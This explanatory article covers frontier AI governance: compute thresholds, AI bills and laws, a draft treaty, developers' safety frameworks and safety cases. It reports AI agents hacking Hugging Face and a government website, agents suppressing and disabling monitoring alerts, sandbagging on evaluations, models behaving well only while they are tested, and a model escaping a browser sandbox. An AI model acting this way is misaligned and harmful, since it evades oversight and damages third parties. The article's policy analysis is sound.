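# Governing advanced AI: safety standards, law, treaties and who should have access

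## What governing advanced AI means

Governing advanced AI means making and enforcing rules for the people who build, hold and use the most capable AI systems. These systems, called frontier models, are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Few companies can build one; two of the best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this small number as a practical advantage, since a government can deal with a handful of firms without first building a large new bureaucracy. Companies set some of the rules themselves, legislatures and courts set others, and states could add more by treaty. People disagree about how strict the rules should be and whether few or many people should hold the technology.

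### How developers make, keep and use a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. What it does depends on the strength of the connections between them, and each strength is a number called a weight. A process called training sets the weights, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes AI development in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, image or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes an error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on narrower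 material and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the rest. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software, such as content filters and web access, to make a product. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The scale of training is usually measured by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

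Training an advanced model is expensive, slow and hard to hide, but the result is a file that can fit on a portable drive. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and train it further. Even without the file, a rival can capture part of the model's ability by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's outputs.

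A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. The developer can then log what customers do, filter their requests and cut them off. If a developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, it usually cannot monitor what people do with them.

A third kind of use, which the public hardly sees, is internal deployment. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define this as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot would get, such as permission to read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Internal use generates none of the complaints, press coverage or tests by outside researchers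 that a public product does. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where the regulator has inspectors on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before and during testing. Most duties in AI law begin when a company releases something, which leaves a gap for internal use. The size of that gap depends partly on how the law is interpreted. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could also cover internal use.

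### What the strongest models could do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture bearing on how prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that he found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI's mathematical milestone of 2025 was gold-medal performance on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

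AI models are similarly skilled at computer security. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to break into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test that was supposed to be isolated.

Anthropic had not released the version of Claude behind the proof. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell. The sources are unnamed and outsiders cannot check their claim, though the proof makes it easier to believe.

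Anyone with enough computing power can check Alpöge's proof without trusting Claude, but nobody has a comparable way to check the claim that a model will behave well. As Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out, the verification confirms one piece of mathematics and doesn't show whether the model is safe in other uses.

### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Underground marketplaces already sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill a cyberattack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Biological weapons are a more speculative worry. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. These safeguards were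 a precaution and are not evidence that anyone had tried to use a model this way.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. It can happen without anyone intending harm. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts a series of misalignment incidents that became public after the summer, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, which is arguably worse. Neither episode meets the full definition, because OpenAI found out and was still in control of its systems afterwards. But companies rely on monitoring to discover such behavior, so the October report concerns the safeguard that kept these incidents small.

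Concentration of power means that a small group gains, through AI, power that others can no longer check. It is the hardest of the three to illustrate because nobody has yet documented a clear case. The closest example is the debate that Mills describes inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use. If they did, the two firms would have research and hacking ability that no government, competitor or university could buy. That advantage alone would fall short of unchecked power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point to mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression as ways to turn such an advantage into unchecked power. The companies had not decided to withhold their models when Mills's article appeared, and OpenAI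 had released two new ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use the week before.

A remedy for one of these harms can worsen another. Keeping a strong model in-house denies it to criminals but gives its owner a private advantage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued for spreading the technology widely, writing that the safer future is one "where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Withholding a model also does little about loss of control, since the model still operates inside the company. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

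### Why a developer's own prudence may fall short

Developers say that they take all this seriously, and some of them plainly do. Why not leave it to them?

One reason is that part of the harm falls on people other than the developer, which economists call an externality. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model early, but early release carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it expects to profit from early release. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $510 million, which is more than the gain. The developer can therefore make the wrong decision without being reckless or misjudging the odds. Hugging Face is a small real example, since it had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test.

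The externality argument leaves out the benefits that outsiders get from releases. If early release also brought patients and scientists $600 million of benefit that the developer could not charge for, it would be worthwhile overall, and a developer that counted only its own gains and losses might well wait too long. The argument therefore shows that a developer's private calculation is a poor guide when the possible accident is very large, as it usually is for catastrophic risks, but not that developers always move too fast. Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back onto the company, but only after the damage is done, and no company can pay more than it owns.

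The other reason is competition. A developer that slows down alone loses customers and investors, while a rival builds the dangerous model anyway. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They cite Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would go ahead without him. States face a version of the same problem with each other. Consistent with this pattern, Pachocki argued on 22 November 2026 for an industry-wide limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them. Exame noted that his proposal did not commit OpenAI to stop.

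Since the summer of 2026, companies under heavy competitive pressure have accepted delays, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. OpenAI paused some of its internal training and postponed a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its own safety criteria, and Anthropic put off a stage of pre-training to improve security. These cases don't show how much delay a company could bear. OpenAI was selling the successor model by 17 November, and employees of both firms told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety when the choice became expensive.

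### Four instruments

A safety standard is a written statement of what a developer should do before it trains, uses or releases a model. The developer may write its own, as OpenAI did in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), or an outside body may write one for the industry. OpenAI's paper holds that developers should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, it says, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". People who know the technology can write standards quickly, but a standard alone compels nobody, and its author can rewrite it. On 12 September Altman pledged to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with the access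 that employees have, a pledge nobody outside the company could enforce. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, whose access depends on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the pledge.

Law binds everyone in a territory whether they agree or not, and courts can order a company to change what it does. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither legal ground is specific to AI. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to make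 OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those he calls risky. Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and such a claim is one way that a voluntary standard can acquire legal force. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and Bonta's claims remain allegations.

How well a law works depends on the information officials can get. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on frontier models, covers internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that it requires summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and that it sets up no independent check on those summaries. California's courts also have little power over laboratories in other countries.

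In a treaty, states accept obligations towards each other and then impose them on their own companies. The familiar model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection. But it does not bind states that never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. The most explicit example for frontier AI is still a draft, written by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to make it safe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ceiling is about a hundredth of the size of the largest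 runs of 2025, so companies could not train another model on the scale of the current leaders, though people could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty is missing.

A rule on access determines who may use a capability and on what terms. It can be part of a safety standard, a law or a treaty, or it can rest only on a government's request. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the first preview of its model GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government had asked for time to assess what the model could do. OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, note that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyberattack capabilities. An access rule can work quickly and precisely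 as long as the developer holds the weights, because the developer can refuse to serve a user. It cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen, and a limit on customers does not stop the developer's own staff from using the model.

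## Which systems the rules cover

Companies need to be able to tell whether a rule about frontier models applies to them, and a definition such as "at or near the highest capability that exists" is too vague for that. Lawmakers therefore set numerical thresholds for training compute, capability, training cost, company revenue or number of users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Because risk varies continuously, any threshold will cover some models and exclude others that are nearly identical.

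### What each measure picks out

Training compute can be worked out from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10^25 operations would keep some 5,300 of them busy for ten weeks at full speed. Companies plan runs of this size carefully and know the approximate total before they start. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that a cloud provider can also confirm the total without seeing the model. The measure wrongly includes large models that turn out to be harmless and misses small models with a dangerous speciality. Specialised biology tools, for example, generally need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model.

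Capability is a more direct measure of danger. Testers can check whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network, but only once training is under way. It is especially hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. A company can choose tests that flatter its model. The company, or even the model itself, can also lower the results on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A capability threshold therefore tends to miss models with abilities that testers failed to find. It can also include models whose abilities do little harm because society has good defences against them.

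Training cost, like compute, can be estimated in advance. Heim and Koessler estimate that the final training run of a model using 10^26 operations costs about $70 million at 2024 rental prices. A cost test covers wasteful projects but misses frugal ones. It also loosens over time, since a fixed sum buys more operations as chips improve.

Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare universities and start-ups the expense of compliance. But a company's revenue is known only after the accounting period ends, and a threshold misses laboratories funded by investors or a government. Revenue also indicates little about the model itself, so a threshold alone would cover rich companies with weak models. Lawmakers therefore usually combine it with another test.

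A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow with reach, such as a chatbot's effects on children, and the EU already applies one of 45 million monthly users to online platforms. It works poorly for misuse, where one skilled attacker may be enough, and it also catches popular models that are harmless. The number of users is known only after release, and nobody can reliably count the users of a model that people download and run on their own machines.

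### The lines in laws, bills and a draft treaty

American proposals tend to combine several tests. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill on federal oversight of developers, classifies models by compute and companies by money. The House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, measures compute by its cost. Utah's HB 286, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), also had a test based on users.

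| Rule | Status, late November 2026 | Test of the model | Test of the company or its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None for the presumption; 10,000 registered business users count towards a separate designation |
| California's SB 53 | Law | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
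| FRONTIER Act | Bill | More than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Compute worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices | Offered to third parties, with at least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year |
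| Utah's HB 286 | Died in the state senate | More than 10^26 operations | Heaviest duties from $500 million a year; child-protection plans for certain chatbots with 1 million monthly users |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | Above 10^24 FLOP forbidden; from 10^22 to 10^24 monitored; further training of an existing model above 10^23 forbidden | None |

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which also set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order has since been revoked, but the 10^26 figure also appears in a 2025 Senate bill on federal testing of advanced AI, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

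In the EU, a provider whose model is above the 10^25 threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its capabilities. In the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the bill whatever it can do. The company test also has a gap. It requires both conditions to hold, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on AI and sold nothing would not count as a "large" developer.

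At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The two bills therefore started with similar thresholds, but the dollar threshold corresponds to more operations as computing gets cheaper. The wording is also open to dispute, because the computing power used to "develop" a system could include experiments and failed runs as well as the final run.

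### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same result with fewer operations. If the number needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train will take 10^22 after a little over four years. Monitoring under the treaty draft begins at 10^22, so a project could by then match the once-forbidden model without asking for permission.

A reasonable guess is that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a given model about threefold a year. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) says in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that better algorithms and hardware have together been cutting the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, about fourfold a year. Heim and Koessler report that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing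 four by 1.4 leaves a little under three for algorithms.

The true rate could be quite different, since few papers have measured it and it varies with the ability one tracks. If the requirement fell twofold a year, the 10^24 model would still need 2.5 × 10^23 after two years. If it fell tenfold a year, the model would reach the 10^22 line in that time. A treaty would need review every few years at the slower rate and almost constantly at the faster one.

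Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, while missing efficient new models that have the same abilities as an older, regulated one.

Heim and Koessler give reasons for moving the compute threshold in either direction. A regulator might lower it as algorithms improve, or raise it if evidence shows that the models just above it are harmless, if society's defences get stronger, or if many small companies come into scope. The EU lets the Commission amend its threshold, and the Kill Switch Act calls for yearly updates to its definitions. The FRONTIER Act tells the regulator to take algorithmic progress into account but lets it only raise the thresholds,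 so Congress would have to act if efficient models below 10^26 became dangerous.

### The argument over compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk through a chain of correlations. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors in a fairly regular way, a pattern known as scaling laws. Fewer errors tend to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more potential for harm. These correlations are loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They therefore argue that compute should only decide which developers must notify the government and examine their models, and that the results of that examination should decide which safeguards they need. They think compute suits the first job because it is easy to measure, available early and hard to get around, since a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse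 model.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to use compute thresholds to decide which systems the rules cover. She notes that small models have overtaken larger ones. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many weights, and on one public leaderboard, the best score among models with at most 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over another threshold.

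The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks, because it sorts models by their number of weights and not by training compute. A small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than a large one trained on little. The leaderboard evidence also compares models from different years, and better methods help large models too. Heim and Koessler can accept that matching earlier frontier models takes less compute over time and still expect the largest training runs of any given year to produce most of the models worth examining. Hooker's 2024 objection that no released model reached the American threshold was fair then, but the largest runs have probably passed it since.

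Her objections to how training compute is counted are harder to dismiss. When one company trains a model and another continues the training, it is unclear who should add up the total. The rules she reviewed also did not specify how to count models that activate only a fraction of their weights for each piece of text. Drafters have since closed some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning, and Scher and colleagues count low-precision arithmetic in a way that stops developers from using it to shrink the total. Special thresholds create further loopholes. A developer could have avoided the executive order's lower threshold for biology by keeping biological data just under half of the training material.

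Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. But a percentile selects the same share of models whether all of that year's models are safe or most are dangerous. Developers also could not be sure in advance whether their models would be covered. And an index that includes test results cannot be calculated until there is a model to test.

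Much of the disagreement is about what happens to a model that crosses the threshold. A false alarm does little harm if the developer only has to notify someone and run tests. Under the treaty draft, the same crude measure determines whether a training run is legal at all, which goes against Heim and Koessler's advice to attach lighter requirements to cruder measures. Scher and colleagues defend the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows where danger begins and that setting the ceiling too high could be disastrous. Their argument therefore depends on how likely one thinks the disaster is.

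When compute is used as a first filter, the second round of testing can clear a harmless model selected by mistake, but it cannot find a dangerous model that was never selected. Hooker's criticism still mostly holds here, and the problem is a good reason to have a second way to bring models under the rules, such as the EU's power to designate them by capability.

### Reasoning models, distilled models and models kept in-house

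A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a user can have it try many solutions and keep the best. Both use compute at run time, which a training threshold does not count. Ord uses a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in run-time compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would then perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which is above every threshold in the table except the treaty's.

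Heim and Koessler expected much less. They cited estimates that improvements after the main training run are worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. A 20-fold gain would lift the 10^24 model to the equivalent of 2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold but below the American one. However, they wrote before reasoning models became common, and OpenAI later showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as a smaller reasoning model. Ord's figure is also an extrapolation, and with many methods more compute eventually stops helping. Extra thinking helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so the problem is probably most serious for hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether an attempt worked.

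A regulator could add run-time compute to the total, but the amount depends on what each user does with the model. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. As reasoning becomes standard, the lower threshold would also become the threshold for nearly every model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no duty tied to run-time compute in the EU Act, the revoked American order or Britain's voluntary code. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for a first screening.

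Distillation is another way to avoid the threshold. The smaller model, called the student, can be nearly as capable as its large teacher while its own training compute stays below the threshold. The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes this route under the EU Act and notes that it may fail, because the Act also allows classification by capability. The Act's preamble, as Heim and Koessler quote it, also counts the compute spent on generating synthetic data. That would include producing the teacher's answers, though apparently not the much larger amount of compute used to train the teacher. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions neither, so a student trained from scratch below 10^26 would fall outside it, however dangerous its teacher.

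Compute thresholds work better than other criteria for models that a company never releases. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes one that has only started training a frontier model, and the EU Act requires providers to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Capability tests can also cover an unreleased model, but the developer controls the model and usually the results. Revenue and user counts fail if they apply to the model itself, because an unreleased model has no customers.

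The Kill Switch Act shows how this can happen. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Yet it covers only technology that a company offers to third parties, and the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The revenue test could also delay coverage of a new model after its release, because it is based on what the technology earned in the previous calendar year. The bill leaves open whether a new version counts as the same technology as its predecessor.

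## Developers' own safety standards

A legal threshold determines which models a rule covers, but what their developers must do depends on a safety standard. Developers have written most of the standards for frontier models themselves.

### Process and performance standards

A process standard lists steps that a company must follow, such as assessing risks, naming a person responsible and keeping records. A performance standard sets a level of risk that the company must stay below but lets it choose how. For example, aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

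ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies issued in 2023, is a process standard. To be certified, a company sets a policy for its AI, assesses the risks, assigns duties and reviews the results, and an outside certifier checks that it does. The company decides how much risk to accept, so it could hold a certificate and still have a dangerous model. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and sorts the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable either. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to accompany the EU AI Act, and a company that follows the finished versions will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Some of this work concerns results, such as accuracy and resistance to attack, but much of it concerns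 process, and it is aimed more at uses such as hiring software than at frontier models.

Performance standards are rare in AI because performance is hard to measure. If a model makes no serious error in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing a rate below one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a serious error, all resembling real use. Aircraft engineers can avoid running that many trials by combining the known failure rates of parts, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates.

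Frontier safety frameworks fall in between. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a performance standard, but it sets no numerical limit on the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001 as an influence and explains how the company meets Californian and EU requirements. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

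### From threshold to decision

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a pattern that developers' frameworks share. The developer names a dangerous capability, tests for it, and adds safeguards once a model has it. If the safeguards are inadequate, the developer stops. OpenAI applies this pattern to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each.

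In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

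OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that classification as a precaution. This was in line with its plan, described in *Strengthening cyber resilience*, to evaluate every new model as though it could reach that level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

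The evaluation behind that rating shows how quickly tests stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then tested it against a well-defended browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control.

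OpenAI needed safeguards against criminals using Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own. To hinder criminals, it trained the model to refuse more often. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would be weak protection because an attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also added automatic filters and monitored risky accounts more closely. To test whether Astra would attack on its own, OpenAI gave models a very hard task and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. Astra attempted a break-in in none of the tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted one in 56% of them.

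Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI decided to release Astra widely but to limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers and later to members of an access programme for defenders. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

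Eight weeks after the first Critical rating, OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.1 Terra and released it to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu subscribers. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold* (2026), Terra keeps Astra's protections and costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI gives reading invoices as an example of its use. In November OpenAI rated a specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical and sold it only to vetted customers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* lists what OpenAI's researchers found with it, including 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla has begun to fix.

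A "Critical" rating now calls for a class of safeguards, although a reader of the 2025 framework might have expected it to require a halt. The wording allows this because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. For 25 days in August, OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical, paused the work that fell short of its new security controls and continued the rest. It confirmed the rating in the same announcement that declared the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had applied its strictest controls to Astra from the day it suspected the rating, but a company that chooses when to confirm a threshold thereby controls when the rule to halt takes effect.

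Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns help for more expert groups with novel weapons that have the potential for far greater damage. These correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds for the same field. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

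That judgement is harder to check than OpenAI's. Testers can run a cyberattack on a test machine to see whether it works, but they can't responsibly build a new pathogen to find out whether the model's advice was good enough. They have to rely on quizzes, expert opinion and partial laboratory tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons. Revising a badly worded threshold is sensible, but when the developer does so while its models are approaching it, outsiders have to trust its motives.

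The safeguards are easier to test than the threshold. Anthropic aimed to build an automated attacker that could find as many jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal in October 2026, three months early. Anthropic judged its own success here too, but it at least had to match outsiders' results, a test it could have failed.

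### What a safety case must show

When a threshold indicates that a developer needs safeguards, a safety case has to explain why those safeguards are enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the idea that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. They do this by breaking the claim of safety into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries and stress that the argument must be defensible, so good test results alone do not qualify.

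The easiest argument to defend is that a model is too weak to do the harm in question. Astra's test results mean that OpenAI can no longer make this argument about hacking. It must instead argue that Astra will not attempt an attack unprompted, and that safeguards would stop both the model and a malicious user. These claims need much more evidence because they concern behaviour in situations that nobody has tested yet.

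Anthropic's August report has a structure much like a safety case. It makes eight main claims about the danger that a model might secretly work against its developers. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that Anthropic has failed to notice. Another is that, if such misalignment existed, catastrophic harm would be only "somewhat likely" to be prevented. The argument therefore depends mostly on the first claim. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour.

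The argument is weakest here because the pieces of evidence may share a flaw. Suppose two checks would each miss a misaligned model one time in five. If they fail independently, both miss it one time in 25. If they fail for the same reason, perhaps because the model recognises a test and behaves well until it is over, both miss it one time in five and the second check adds nothing. Anthropic lists this among its report's limitations, along with the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and that dangerous traits appear suddenly as models grow. Astra never cheated when offered the chance, but it too may have recognised that it was being tested.

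A safety case must also show that the developer has thought of every important way things could go wrong. The July attack on Hugging Face illustrates how hard that is. Anthropic states this explicitly as the seventh of its eight claims, but no test can confirm it.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety documentation before frontier training runs continue. It conceded that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Its guidelines cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they leave out deployment inside and outside the company. The practical suggestions include tamper-proof records of agents' actions and alarms that pause a run automatically.

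Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, a colleague from outside the team that wrote the safety case must write a dissent that looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk, and the team must reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The guidelines also call for the company to publish the results of its investigations into serious incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but still would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wanted board members and technical staff to hold vetoes too, since all the named reviewers sit at about the same level of management. He also wanted a model's attempt to misbehave to count as an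 incident even when a safeguard stops it.

By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

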